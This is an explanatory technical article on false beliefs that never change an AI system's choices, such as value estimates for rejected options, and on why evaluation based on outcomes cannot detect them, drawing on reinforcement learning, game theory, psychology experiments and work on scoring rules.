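# Behaviorally Inert False Beliefs in AI Systems, and Why Outcome-Based Evaluation Misses Them

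## What is a behaviorally inert false belief?

A behaviorally inert false belief is a mistaken belief that doesn't change a system's choices, and so doesn't change its results, in the situations where people evaluate it. The idea applies to any AI system that chooses among options by estimating the result of each. Such a system can pick the right option and still be badly wrong about the ones it rejected. Only the chosen option produces a result, so the recorded results don't show the mistake.

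In the simplest case, a delivery robot can reach its customers by route A, B or C. Each route has a true value, which is the reward a trip along it would actually earn, and the robot has an estimate of that value.

| Route | True value | Robot's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | none |
| B | 7 | 2 | 5 too low |
| C | 4 | 6 | 2 too high |

The robot takes A every time, expecting 10 and receiving 10. Its estimates are off by 5 for B and by 2 for C, and it ranks those two in the wrong order, but it will never discover either error by taking A.

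Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has standard terms for the parts of this example. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. The robot's policy is "take A". Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the learner's whole job as finding a good policy. Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), defines an *action value* as the total future reward expected if the system takes a given action once in a given situation and then follows a stated policy. A delivery is a single decision, so the action value of a route is the reward for one trip. A *greedy choice* is the option with the highest estimated value, which for the robot is A. *Exploration* means sometimes taking an option other than the one currently rated best to learn about it, which this robot never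 does.

*Regret* is the reward lost by not taking the best available option. The best route gives a reward of 10 and the robot earns 10 on every trip, so its regret is always zero. A robot that always took C would have a regret of 6 per trip. *Outcome-based evaluation* judges a system only by the results of the choices it made. A fleet manager who checks total reward, late parcels or regret is evaluating outcomes, and the robot is perfect by all three measures. A second robot with exact estimates for all three routes would produce an identical log.

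### What counts as a belief

For evaluation, a working definition of a belief is a state of the system that represents something about the world, that the system can use when making a choice, and that can be right or wrong. The robot's beliefs are the value estimates in its table of three numbers. In a system with a *world model*, which predicts the results of actions, a belief is a predicted consequence, such as a traffic jam on route B. In a *reward model*, which is trained to score answers in place of human judges while developers train another system, it is the score given to an answer. In a language model, it is a proposition encoded in the model's internal state or stated in its text.

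The term "belief state" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning. Murphy uses it for a probability distribution over whatever the system cannot observe, which the system updates by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The robot has no such distribution. It stores only three numbers, with no measure of uncertainty for any of them.

An evaluator can call a value estimate false only after specifying which policy follows the action. An action's value includes everything that comes later, so the same chess move can be worth a lot to a player who follows it up well and little to one who doesn't. The three-route example doesn't have this problem because no further actions follow a delivery.

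With language models, the first question is whether there is a belief to evaluate. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The use requirement matters most for inert beliefs. It requires the model to draw on its internal marking of a sentence as true or false when working out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they find the behavioral evidence thin. An experimenter can give a person a reason to report honestly by paying for accurate forecasts, but cannot pay a language model.

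*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related problem. In pure conversation, a model's utterances are its only actions. If a chat model asserts one thing and then the opposite, there is no other behavior to check, and it is unclear which assertion reflects its belief. The model's goals are also uncertain, whereas the robot's goal is known, so an odd choice by a language model could come from an odd belief or an odd goal. It is therefore safer to treat what a model represents and what it asserts as separate candidates for belief, and not to take evidence of one as evidence of the other.

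### When an error is inert

A false belief is inert when three conditions hold together:

1. The error leaves the top-ranked option unchanged in every situation under evaluation.
2. Nobody, the system included, observes what the rejected option would have produced.
3. Nothing else measures the belief.

The robot's false estimates meet the ranking condition. Route A still ranks first if we correct the estimate for route B from 2 to 7, the estimate for route C from 6 to 4, or both. Since the robot correctly estimates A at 10, it drives the same way with any estimates for B and C below 10.

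An error about A itself would be another matter. A robot that expected 12 from A and received 10 would have a failed prediction in its log after one trip. So inert false beliefs concern rejected options. They are typically *off-path beliefs*, beliefs about what would happen in situations that the system's own choices never bring about. (Game theorists study a close relative, self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs fit everything that player observes and may be wrong about the rest.)

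In reinforcement learning, a system normally doesn't observe the results of actions it didn't take. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, the learner receives the reward for its chosen action but isn't told which action would have been best. Exploration lets it observe some of the alternatives. Murphy describes a common rule in which the system makes the greedy choice most of the time and picks at random with some small probability. If that probability were 0.1, the robot would drive route B on about 33 trips in every thousand, which is plenty to notice that the route's reward is 7 rather than the 2 it expected. It would drive C about as often. Over those thousand trips, the robot would lose roughly 300 units of reward out of a possible 10,000 by exploring.

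Measuring a false belief by other means can also end its inertness. An operator might print out the robot's estimates and compare them with known values, or someone might pay for forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the Brier score, under which a forecaster who assigned probability x to something that turns out true earns 1 − (1 − x)². A mistaken probability then lowers the expected payment even if it changes no other decision. But a forecast can't be scored without an outcome, so measuring the belief often requires observing the rejected option. For example, somebody has to drive route B to score a forecast about it.

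Whether a false belief is inert therefore depends on the situations in the evaluation and on who observes what, so an engineer could not determine it from the robot's numbers alone.

### The action gap

How wrong the estimates can be before the choice changes depends partly on the *action gap*, the difference in true value between the best option and the second-best. Farahmand defined it for two actions in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), and *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) extends the definition to any number. For the robot, the gap is 10 − 7 = 3.

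The greedy choice is right if every estimate is off by less than half the gap between the best and second-best true values. Errors of exactly half the gap can produce a tie. Suppose no estimate is off by more than e. Then the estimate for the best option is at least its true value minus e, and every other estimate is at most the second-best true value plus e. The best option therefore has the highest estimate as long as the gap is larger than 2e. Half the robot's gap is 1.5. If all its errors are smaller than that, its estimate for A stays above 8.5 and its estimates for B and C stay below 8.5, with C far lower.

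The robot's actual errors are 0, 5 and 2. Two of the three break the limit and the robot still chooses correctly, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The limit covers the worst case, in which a system underrates the best option and overrates the second-best. The robot's large error is harmless because it underrates B, an option it should reject anyway. No amount of underrating B would matter, and the robot could value it at minus one million and still drive the same way. The robot does overrate C by 2, but C's true value is 6 below A's, so A still ranks first.

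Farahmand wanted to explain why, as practitioners had noticed, agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. One demonstration used a chain of 500 states and value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow. After k rounds, the largest error in the values had shrunk roughly in proportion to 0.95 to the power k. The loss in performance shrank much faster, roughly as 0.95 to the power 1.85k. At fifty rounds, those rates correspond to about 8 percent of the starting scale for the value error and under 1 percent for the performance loss. Kaelbling and colleagues had also reported from practice that the greedy policy is often optimal long before the values have converged.

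Farahmand's main theorem generalizes this relation for two-action problems. It bounds regret by a constant times the largest value error raised to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ (zeta) is larger when small gaps are rarer. Halving the error halves the bound when ζ is 0, which assumes nothing about the gaps, and cuts it to a quarter when ζ is 1. A smaller gap makes a wrong choice more likely but reduces the regret it causes. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) concludes that estimates can be quite inaccurate over a large part of a problem while the greedy policy stays the same.

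This helps anyone who only wants good performance, but it makes it harder to infer accurate beliefs from that performance. A system can have low regret and still have large errors in its beliefs, and the wider the gaps, the larger those errors can be.

The measure has a known weakness in tasks with many steps. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* argues that the action gap counts only the value lost by departing from the best action once. It proposes a *policy gap* instead, the smallest difference in value at a given state between one policy and any other policy that acts differently there. The distinction does not matter for one-off deliveries. In a long game, the same misjudgment could recur, so the action gap may understate how much value the wrong ranking would lose.

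### Inert beliefs and learning traps

Suppose now that route B is worth 12. The robot still estimates B at 2, so it takes A and receives the 10 it predicted, but it earns 2 less on every trip than it would on B. This is a *learning trap*, a false belief that keeps a learner away from a better option and so keeps it from discovering that the option is better.

| Case | True value of B | Estimate of B | Reward per trip | Regret per trip |
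|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief | 7 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Inert false belief | 7 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Learning trap | 12 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The robot earns the same in all three cases. An engineer who knew the true value of every route could compute the regret and detect the trap, but usually nobody knows the alternatives that well, so the loss goes unnoticed. Even an engineer with that knowledge would miss the inert belief if they looked only at regret, which is zero because the robot is losing nothing.

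Kaelbling and colleagues describe how greedy choice can trap a learner. If a few unlucky early samples make the best action look worse than an inferior one, the learner settles on the inferior one and the best action is left "starved of data". *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) uses "learning trap" more broadly, for any stable false belief that forms despite extensive experience, and includes people, organizations, animals and machines among those affected. In its experiments, people reliably fell into a trap that arises from selective attention, even when the researchers added measures that should have helped.

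On that broad usage, an inert belief could also be a learning trap. The narrower sense is more useful for evaluation because correcting the belief has different effects in the two cases. A trap is already reducing reward, so exploration may gain more reward than it loses. Correcting an inert belief uses resources and gains no reward until something changes. That change can happen outside the robot. If the city resurfaces route B and its value rises from 7 to 12, the inert belief becomes a trap.

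### Can a belief that changes nothing be a belief?

The traditional dispositional account of belief raises an objection to the idea of a behaviorally inert belief. On this account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out, to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true. If the robot's low estimate of B never affects what the robot does, then perhaps the estimate is only a number in memory and not a belief about B.

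A disposition can exist without ever being triggered, though. Dry salt in a cupboard is still soluble in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions an American homebody who believes that there is at least one church in Nice, and who may never have occasion to act on that belief. This person is ready to act on it in circumstances that happen not to arise. Likewise, a false belief is inert only relative to a set of situations. The robot's errors have no effect on an ordinary morning, but if route A closed, the robot would take C.

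The edge of that set can be sharp. Suppose the operator charges a toll on A, and the robot subtracts it from its estimate. With a toll below 3, A is still the best route, and the robot takes it. With a toll between 3 and 4, A nets less than the 7 the robot would get from B, but the robot stays on A because it wrongly values C at 6 and sees no better alternative. Above 4, it switches to C and collects 4. The robot's errors are therefore inert when the toll is below 3, but not above it. This threshold is the action gap again, the amount A can decline before another route becomes the best one.

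The objection does succeed against a number stored in a file that the route-choosing program never opens under any circumstances. That number is not a belief in the working sense, and it fails Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use. But the robot reads its 2 for route B before every trip and compares it with 10 and 6, so that number is used in every decision, although it never changes the outcome.

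Whether language models have such dispositions is partly an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, assumed that a model has a single degree of belief, between 0 and 1, about each yes-or-no fact. They tested whether a degree of belief inferred from some of the model's answers would predict its other answers. The three domains were screening patients for chronic kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They made 16 different requests about each of 500 cases per domain, including requests for probability judgments, plain decisions and bets at stated odds.

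For highly capable models, the inferred belief ranked the held-out answers well, with concordance scores between 0.8 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even for ways of framing a decision that the researchers hadn't used to fit their method. This roughly supports the dispositional reply, which requires that a belief measured in one situation predict choices in another, although the experiment tested beliefs about yes-or-no facts, not about the values of rejected options. Less capable models scored much lower. When a weak model says something false about an option it rejected, the remark may not reflect any stable belief that could affect its choices in a different situation.

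## Why does further experience not correct it?

Experience can correct a belief only if it includes observations that bear on that belief, and a system's own choices determine which observations it gets. The delivery robot takes route A because its estimate for A is 10 and its estimates for the other two routes are 6 and 2. Each trip gives it a reward for A and no information about B or C. The estimate for A was already right, so all three estimates stay the same and the robot takes A again the next morning. After ten thousand trips, it knows no more about B than it did at the start. A better learning rule wouldn't help, because trips along A contain no information about B.

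This description is exact for a system that stores its estimates in a table. In a neural network, the estimates share weights, so training on A can also shift the estimate for B. But that shift isn't based on evidence about B and may go in either direction.

### Where the loop settles

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) formally define the end point of this loop. Their agent is unsure which causal model is true, where a causal model is a set of equations for how some variables determine others. It picks the action with the highest expected value, counting both the immediate payoff and how useful any new information would be for later choices. A *steady state* is a combination of beliefs and an action in which the action is optimal given the beliefs, and nothing the agent observes after taking it changes those beliefs.

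One example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises each time, as the tribe's model predicts. Skipping the ritual once would refute the model, but the tribe expects a payoff of 9 from performing it and 0 from skipping it, so it never skips. In a contrasting example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras, expecting this to reduce the number of snakes. Locals breed cobras for the money, many escape, and the snake population grows. The governor's false belief is about the action he chooses, so taking that action exposes the mistake.

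Greater patience would not help the tribe, because its members are certain of their model and so expect to learn nothing from a skipped morning. An agent explores for the sake of later rewards only if it cares about the future and assigns some probability to being wrong. The robot has no measure of uncertainty, so it fails the second requirement.

Halpern and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world an agent of this type always reaches a steady state if the true model is among those it could come to consider. This is because each change of belief rules out at least one of finitely many models. The agent can still hold false beliefs in the steady state, as the tribe does.

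When outcomes depend on chance, the agent may never settle on one model. In one example, two actions each pay off half the time, but the agent considers only two models. In the first, the right-hand action pays off 75 percent of the time and the left-hand action 50 percent. The second swaps these figures. If the agent keeps choosing right, it sees a 50 percent success rate, which favors the model that recommends left. If it then keeps choosing left, the evidence favors the model that recommends right. The agent switches forever and never reaches the truth, which is not among the models it considers. It also has no regret, since both actions are equally good.

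### Beliefs one step and two steps off the path

Game theorists had studied the same problem among several players. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a *self-confirming equilibrium* as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about how the others play, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play, meaning in the situations that actually arise. Beliefs about all other situations may be wrong, and repeating the game never exposes the errors.

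The more familiar Nash equilibrium is stricter, since it requires players to be right about what would happen if they deviated. A later survey, *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009), reports that if players see each other's complete strategies after every round, learning can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. In games with a sequence of moves, players usually see only the moves that someone made, so mistaken beliefs about the other moves can last.

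How long these false beliefs last depends on how far off the equilibrium path they lie. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), also by Fudenberg and Levine, illustrates this with the second law of Hammurabi's code. A person accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took their house. If the accused survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house. The law relies on the false belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why a ruler would use this procedure instead of simply teaching that lightning strikes criminals dead, which would require no judges or witnesses.

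They argue that rational people who care about the future would find out the truth about lightning. Young people would commit a few crimes to see what happens, notice that lightning strikes no more often than before, and keep committing crimes. The false belief is about what follows a single departure from usual behavior, so a potential criminal can test it at any time.

The false belief about the river is two steps off the path. An accuser can test it only by accusing an innocent person, and in the model an accuser gets to act only after a crime. Some illustrative numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that punishment costs a person 100, that half of all people thrown into the river drown regardless of guilt, and that a false accusation is worth 10 to the accuser. The model then gives these payoffs:

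| Accuser's choice | Payoff the accuser expects | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse the guilty person | −50 | −50 |
| Accuse an innocent person | −90 | −40 |

The accuser believes that the innocent always survive, which would make punishment for lying certain, so they expect −90 from a lie. They therefore tell the truth and give up 10 each time. Even a patient accuser stays in this learning trap. Truthful accusers make crime unprofitable, so crimes are rare, and an accuser who accepted the expected loss from trying a lie would wait a long time to use the result. Young criminals do experiment, but they learn that crime is unprofitable, which is true while accusers are honest.

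Fudenberg and Levine prove that the crime-free state can persist in the river game even as lives become very long and players very patient, but that it cannot persist in the lightning game. The river result holds for some starting beliefs but not all, and it would weaken if accusers got frequent chances to act, for example because the criminals themselves were making the accusations. Fudenberg and Levine consider the more robust finding to be that beliefs two steps off the path outlast beliefs closer to it.

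Route B is only one step off the robot's usual path, so a patient robot that allowed for being wrong would test its mistaken belief about B. But if B forks halfway into a bridge and a tunnel, a mistake about the tunnel is two steps off that path. Knowing the truth about the tunnel is useful only on trips along B, which the robot hardly ever makes.

### The hot stove effect

Whether experience corrects an error depends on whether the robot's estimate is too high or too low. If the robot believed that C was worth 12, it would rank C first, drive it once, receive 4 and lower the estimate. But it believes that B is worth 2, so it avoids B and the error stays. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the *hot stove effect*. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky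 and new ones.

But overrating an option doesn't guarantee a correction. A system tries an overrated option only if the error moves it to the top of the ranking, and the robot's actual estimate of 6 for C is too low for that.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that sampling a disappointing option less often is enough to produce the bias, even if the learner never avoids it altogether. Suppose an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, or once more otherwise. The learner's estimate is the plain average of all the payoffs observed. Across many such learners, the estimates average −0.141, and 58.7 percent are below zero.

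Each learner computes its average correctly. The bias comes from how much the early observations count in the final average. After a first average of +1, ten new observations dilute it, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. After a first average of −1, a single new observation dilutes it much less, and the expected final average is −2/3.

Denrell's general proof needs only a few lines. Let u be the option's true average payoff, x₁ the average of the first k observations, and n the number of later observations, which depends on x₁. The first observations make up a share w = k/(k + n) of the total. The later ones are unbiased, so for a given x₁ the expected final average is

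w·x₁ + (1 − w)·u.

The next step is to average this over all the values x₁ could take. Since x₁ itself averages u, the expected value of w·x₁ is u times the average of w, plus the covariance of x₁ and w. The terms containing the average of w cancel, which leaves

expected final average = u + Cov(x₁, w).

If good early results lead to more sampling, then w falls as x₁ rises, the covariance is negative, and the learner underestimates the option on average. This holds for any payoff distribution. In the example, more variable payoffs make the bias larger, which fits Denrell and March's point about risky options. The bias fades as the learner observes more payoffs, so it persists if the learner stops trying the option.

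A Bayesian learner, which weighs evidence by how much of it there is, avoids this bias on average. Its expected belief after both rounds equals its prior mean, because a rational learner can't expect new evidence to move its belief in a known direction. Yet most Bayesian learners still underrate an option they have good reason to sample less. Denrell tests this with the same rule of ten more trials or one, and with true values spread around zero with a variance of 1. In this setup, 53.4 percent of learners finish with a negative belief when the payoff noise also has a variance of 1, and 57.7 percent do when the noise variance is 5. These learners have little evidence, so their beliefs are only mildly negative, and the smaller group of optimists hold stronger beliefs that balance the average.

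### Learning traps in people

Rich and Gureckis produced this kind of error in laboratory experiments. Participants saw a series of objects, such as cartoon bees, and chose to approach or avoid each one. They earned points for approaching a friendly bee and lost points for approaching a dangerous one. A bee was dangerous only if it had two particular features together, for instance spots and antennae. Participants who avoided a bee neither gained nor lost points, and did not learn whether it was dangerous.

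*How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that about 20 percent of participants learned the full rule, while about 45 percent settled on an over-general one, such as avoiding every bee with spots. In this version of the task, approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point and approaching a dangerous one lost 5. Half the spotted bees were dangerous, so approaching them lost 2 points on average, and avoiding them all was sensible for someone who looked only at spots. People who stopped approaching spotted bees were never stung again, and they were typically convinced that they had mastered the task.

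People stay in the trap because they get no feedback on the options they avoid. Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, randomly assigned 214 adults to two groups. One group saw results only for the bees they approached, and the other also saw what would have happened with the bees they avoided. The over-general rule was common in the first group and rare in the second. It earned 8 points per block of 16 bees, compared with 12 for the full rule.

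More practice did not lead trapped people to correct their rule. In one of Budiono and colleagues' experiments, none of 19 trapped participants found the full rule during a second round of learning alone. Of another 25 who could also see the choices, but not the results, of a partner that followed the full rule, about a third found it. Lee and colleagues changed which bees were dangerous partway through their experiment without telling participants. Of the 21 people whose rule kept them away from the affected bees, none noticed the change, and 19 kept using their rule through 96 more trials.

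The participants were people with limited attention, and a program that tracked every combination of features wouldn't make this particular mistake. But the comparison of feedback conditions applies more widely, because most learning systems get the same kind of feedback as the first group.

### A greedy learner with two actions

The trap can also arise in a program with perfect attention and only two options. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng, et al., 2020) analyzes Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and adjusts the estimate toward what the agent observes. In the paper's example, the left action always pays 0.1 and the right action always pays 1. Both estimates start at zero, which is pessimistic because every reward is positive.

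On the first step the estimates are tied, so the agent picks at random. If it picks left, the estimate for left rises to 0.1 while the estimate for right stays at 0, so a greedy agent picks left again. The reward never falls below 0.1, so the agent never tries right. This happens with probability one half, and from then on the agent earns 0.9 less on every step than it would by picking right.

If the agent picks right first, it does as well as possible forever, but it keeps the false belief that left is worth 0, when left is actually worth 0.1. The same program with the same starting values therefore produces a learning trap in half of its runs and an inert false belief in the other half, depending only on how the first tie was broken.

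Rashid and colleagues note that a common remedy, adding a reward bonus for reaching rarely visited situations, does not help here. The agent receives the bonus only for the action it takes, which raises that action's estimate even further above the other's. Pessimistic starting values are also common, because neural networks usually start with estimates near zero, which is low for the many tasks that have no negative rewards.

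### How many options language models try

Language models can act as agents in similar tasks, with their past choices and rewards listed in the prompt. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein et al., 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The prompt described a room with colored buttons, and the model had 50 presses. The researchers measured the share of buttons each model pressed at least once, averaged over 64 problems.

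With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40 percent of them and the two larger models tried 65 percent. With twenty buttons, the larger models tried 45 percent. Without reasoning in writing first, all three models tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons. After about ten presses, the models stopped trying new buttons and kept pressing one that had given a fairly high reward, although they had forty presses left.

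Not knowing how to explore doesn't fully explain this. The largest model was asked to apply the upper confidence bound rule, a standard method that adds a bonus to the score of options the agent has tried less often. It correctly identified the button with the highest score 87 percent of the time. Even when it was right, it more often pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

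Further training with reinforcement learning raised the smallest model's coverage by 12 percent. Adding a reward during training for pressing untried buttons raised coverage more, from about 50 to 70 percent. Having every button pressed once at the start was the simplest change and the most effective. With that information, the largest model performed almost as well as the upper confidence bound rule. It could choose well among options it had data on, but it was weak at collecting the data.

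Coverage measures which buttons a model tried, not what it believed about the others. Gemma 2, from 2024, is also far weaker than current models, and 50 presses are few for 20 buttons, so the exact shares may not hold for newer systems.

Unlike the Q-learning agent, language models also have expectations before their first choice. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) varied the text labels on the options and found that informative labels made models explore less. This improved performance when the labels matched the rewards and severely reduced it when they were misleading. A misleading label can thus give a model a false belief about an option and make it less likely to try that option and correct the belief. The paper also found that models explored much more when rewards were negative than when they were positive but otherwise equivalent. A model that expects positive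 rewards would behave this way, because when rewards are negative, every option it tries turns out worse than expected and the untried ones look better.

### What exploration repairs, and at what cost

Programmers can create that kind of disappointment on purpose by setting the starting values too high. For example, the robot might begin with an estimate of 20 for every route and replace a route's estimate with the actual reward after taking it. It takes A and receives 10, so B and C now look better. It tries both, receives 7 and 4, and returns to A with three correct estimates. The two detours earn 9 fewer units of reward than two trips on A would have. Random exploration on a tenth of trips would lose about that much every 30 trips, for as long as it continued.

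A method that tests each route only at the start would miss a later improvement to B. It can also fail if rewards vary from day to day, because a single bad trip can push B's estimate below A's, and the hot stove effect then keeps it there.

In neural networks, high starting values also tend to disappear before the agent has explored enough. Rashid and colleagues explain that training on the actions an agent has tried changes the estimates for those it hasn't, so untried actions may not stay attractive. They therefore keep the optimism outside the network. When choosing, the agent adds C/(N + 1)^M to each estimate, where N is the number of times it has taken that action in that situation, and C and M are constants. With C = 1 and M = 2, an agent that has picked left once scores left at 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 and right at 0 + 1 = 1, so it picks right next instead of repeating left.

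Counting is difficult in a large environment because an agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to count groups of similar situations. If the groups are too broad, it treats untested actions as familiar. Choosing actions at random avoids counting but rarely takes the agent far off the path. Rashid and colleagues found that an agent exploring at random failed to see much of a 100-state chain with the main reward at the far end.

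Even ideal exploration can leave errors in place. *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) models a shop that learns about demand by trying two prices, weighing the cost of each trial optimally against its future benefit. With some positive probability, the shop still settles on the worse price forever, because after enough unlucky sales results the expected benefit of another trial no longer justifies its cost.

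Denrell and March describe a similar trade-off for learners that adapt slowly or imprecisely. They are less likely to abandon options that start badly, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad. A system that is doing well also has less reason to explore. Halpern and colleagues extend their model to an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete and values discovering something unforeseen. The possibility of such a discovery affects the agent's choices only when the known options have low expected payoffs, so a robot that reliably earns 10 would have little reason to look for surprises on B.

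Exploration happens mostly during training. Developers commonly reduce it as training proceeds and switch it off for deployment, when random actions could cost customers money or put people at risk. High starting values don't help by then either, because training has overwritten them. Many deployed systems also stop learning, so even if roadworks on route A sent the robot along route B, the estimate would stay at 2. If the developer later retrains the robot on its own delivery logs, nearly all the data will again come from route A.

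## Why can a score based on outcomes not find it?

For each decision, an outcome record contains the situation the system faced, the action it chose and the result. A line in the delivery robot's log might be "Tuesday morning, route A, 10". A score based on outcomes is anything an evaluator calculates from such a record, such as total reward or the output of a neural network trained to spot faulty robots. No such score can detect an inert false belief, however long the record is.

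Suppose one robot has accurate estimates of 10, 7 and 4 for routes A, B and C. Another robot also estimates 10 for A, but has false estimates of 2 for B and 6 for C. Both choose A in every situation in the test, so a score based on outcomes can't show which robot has the false estimates.

1. The test presents each situation with some probability, which is the same for both robots.
2. In each situation, both robots choose the same action.
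3. The result depends on the situation and the action. Traffic on route A doesn't respond to a number in the robot's memory.
4. Any particular log entry therefore has the same probability for both robots, namely the probability of the situation times the probability of that result given the situation and the action.
5. If earlier trips affect later ones, the same argument applies to each new entry given the entries before it. Every possible log is then equally likely to come from either robot.
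6. A test is a rule for turning a log into a verdict, so it flags both robots equally often.

If a test wrongly flags 5 percent of robots with accurate beliefs, it also flags exactly 5 percent of robots with false ones. If a Bayesian evaluator knows that 30 percent of a fleet has false beliefs, the evaluator should still assign a given robot a 30 percent probability of having them after a million deliveries, because the delivery log is equally likely whether the robot's beliefs are accurate or false.

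Someone who knew the true value of every route could detect a learning trap but not an inert false belief, and the log doesn't contain all those values. Suppose B is worth 7 in one city and 12 in another, and the same robot always takes A in both. Because the robot never takes B, the two logs have the same distribution, so no test of the log can show whether the robot is in a trap.

The result weakens only gradually if the robots' choices occasionally differ. Suppose they differ in one situation in 10,000, such as a morning when roadworks close route A. A test of 100 trips has at most a 1 percent chance of including such a morning. If it includes none, the logs are again indistinguishable, so the test's rate of catching false beliefs can exceed its false alarm rate by at most 1 percentage point.

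### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes no randomization, no environment shift and no access to the system except through its record.

Randomization can help an evaluator learn what route B is worth. Suppose both robots take a random route on 1 percent of trips and never update their estimates. Their logs now include trips on B, which show that it is worth 7. But the two robots' logs still have the same distribution, because neither robot's estimates affect how often it drives B. To find the error, the evaluator would also need to know what the robot believes about B, and the logs don't provide that.

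Some kinds of randomization do reveal the belief. Many systems, for example, choose each option with a probability that rises with its estimated value. If that probability is proportional to e^(estimate/5), a common type of formula, the accurate robot would drive B on about 30 percent of trips and the mistaken robot on about 12 percent, so a long enough log would be sufficient to tell them apart.

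Changing the environment can distinguish the robots by making them choose differently. If A closes, for example, the accurate robot takes B and the mistaken one takes C. Other kinds of access, such as a printout of the robot's estimates, also have limits. A later section covers one of them, an impossibility theorem on eliciting latent knowledge.

### Paying for forecasts of every option

One possible remedy is to have the system forecast the result of every option and reward it for accuracy. Economists and computer scientists have studied a general version of this, in which an expert forecasts the result of each action, a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one, and the expert's pay depends on the forecasts and the observed result. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives the example of a broadcaster choosing which of two new television shows to air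 in a slot. The broadcaster finds out how many people watch the show it airs, but not how many would have watched the other.

A *scoring rule* sets the expert's pay. It is *strictly proper* if honest forecasts earn more on average than any others. The Brier score is strictly proper when the forecast doesn't affect what happens. But Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule is strictly proper if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, or follows any other deterministic rule.

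They did find a rule with a weaker property, called *quasi-strict* properness. The rule strictly rewards the expert for honesty about the action the decision maker takes, and the expert gains nothing by lying about the others. As Chen and Kash describe it, the rule pays 2p − p² if the chosen action succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the forecast probability of success. If the true probability is q, the average payment is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q and then equals q².

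Suppose the robot arrives on time on 80 percent of trips along A and 60 percent along B. An expert who forecasts 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B sends the robot along A and earns 0.64 on average. An expert who forecasts 0.8 and 0.1 also sends it along A and earns 0.64. An expert who exaggerated B's chances to 0.9 would send the robot along B and earn only 0.27, so the expert has no reason to cause a bad decision. But any forecast for B below 0.8 earns the same, whether the expert is lying or sincerely mistaken.

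This rule treats success and failure differently, so the decision maker has to specify in advance which outcomes are good, which is often hard. A *symmetric* rule, which scores accuracy without regard to which outcome is better, avoids this problem but loses even the weaker guarantee. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The expert's score is the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. Honest forecasts lead to the better action and an average score of −0.69. If the expert instead claims that the better action succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the decision maker takes the worse one. The expert's average score then rises to −0.56 because the worse action's result is easier to predict.

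The conflict can be much larger. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) compares a best action that has several equally likely outcomes with a bad action whose outcome is certain. With ten equally likely outcomes, a version of the Brier score gives an honest expert 0.1 on average for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

A simpler contract gives the expert a share of whatever the decision maker gains, so the expert wants the best action and recommends it. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the decision maker always follows the recommendation, a contract that never rewards bad advice can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended action's results. The expert has no incentive under the contract to be right about what the rejected actions would have led to.

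### Giving every option a chance

The remaining option is to take every action some of the time. Chen and Kash prove that a strictly proper scoring rule exists whenever the decision maker gives every action a positive probability regardless of the forecasts. Theorists call this condition *full support*.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that giving every action some chance of being taken is also necessary if later forecasts are not to affect what an expert expects to earn from an earlier one, as in a market where experts revise each other's forecasts. Their proof closely resembles the one about the two robots. Suppose the decision maker never takes some action, and two experts disagree only about that action. Both expect the same payment for any given forecast, so a forecast that is best for one is also best for the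 other. But their honest forecasts differ, so honesty can't be the unique best policy for both.

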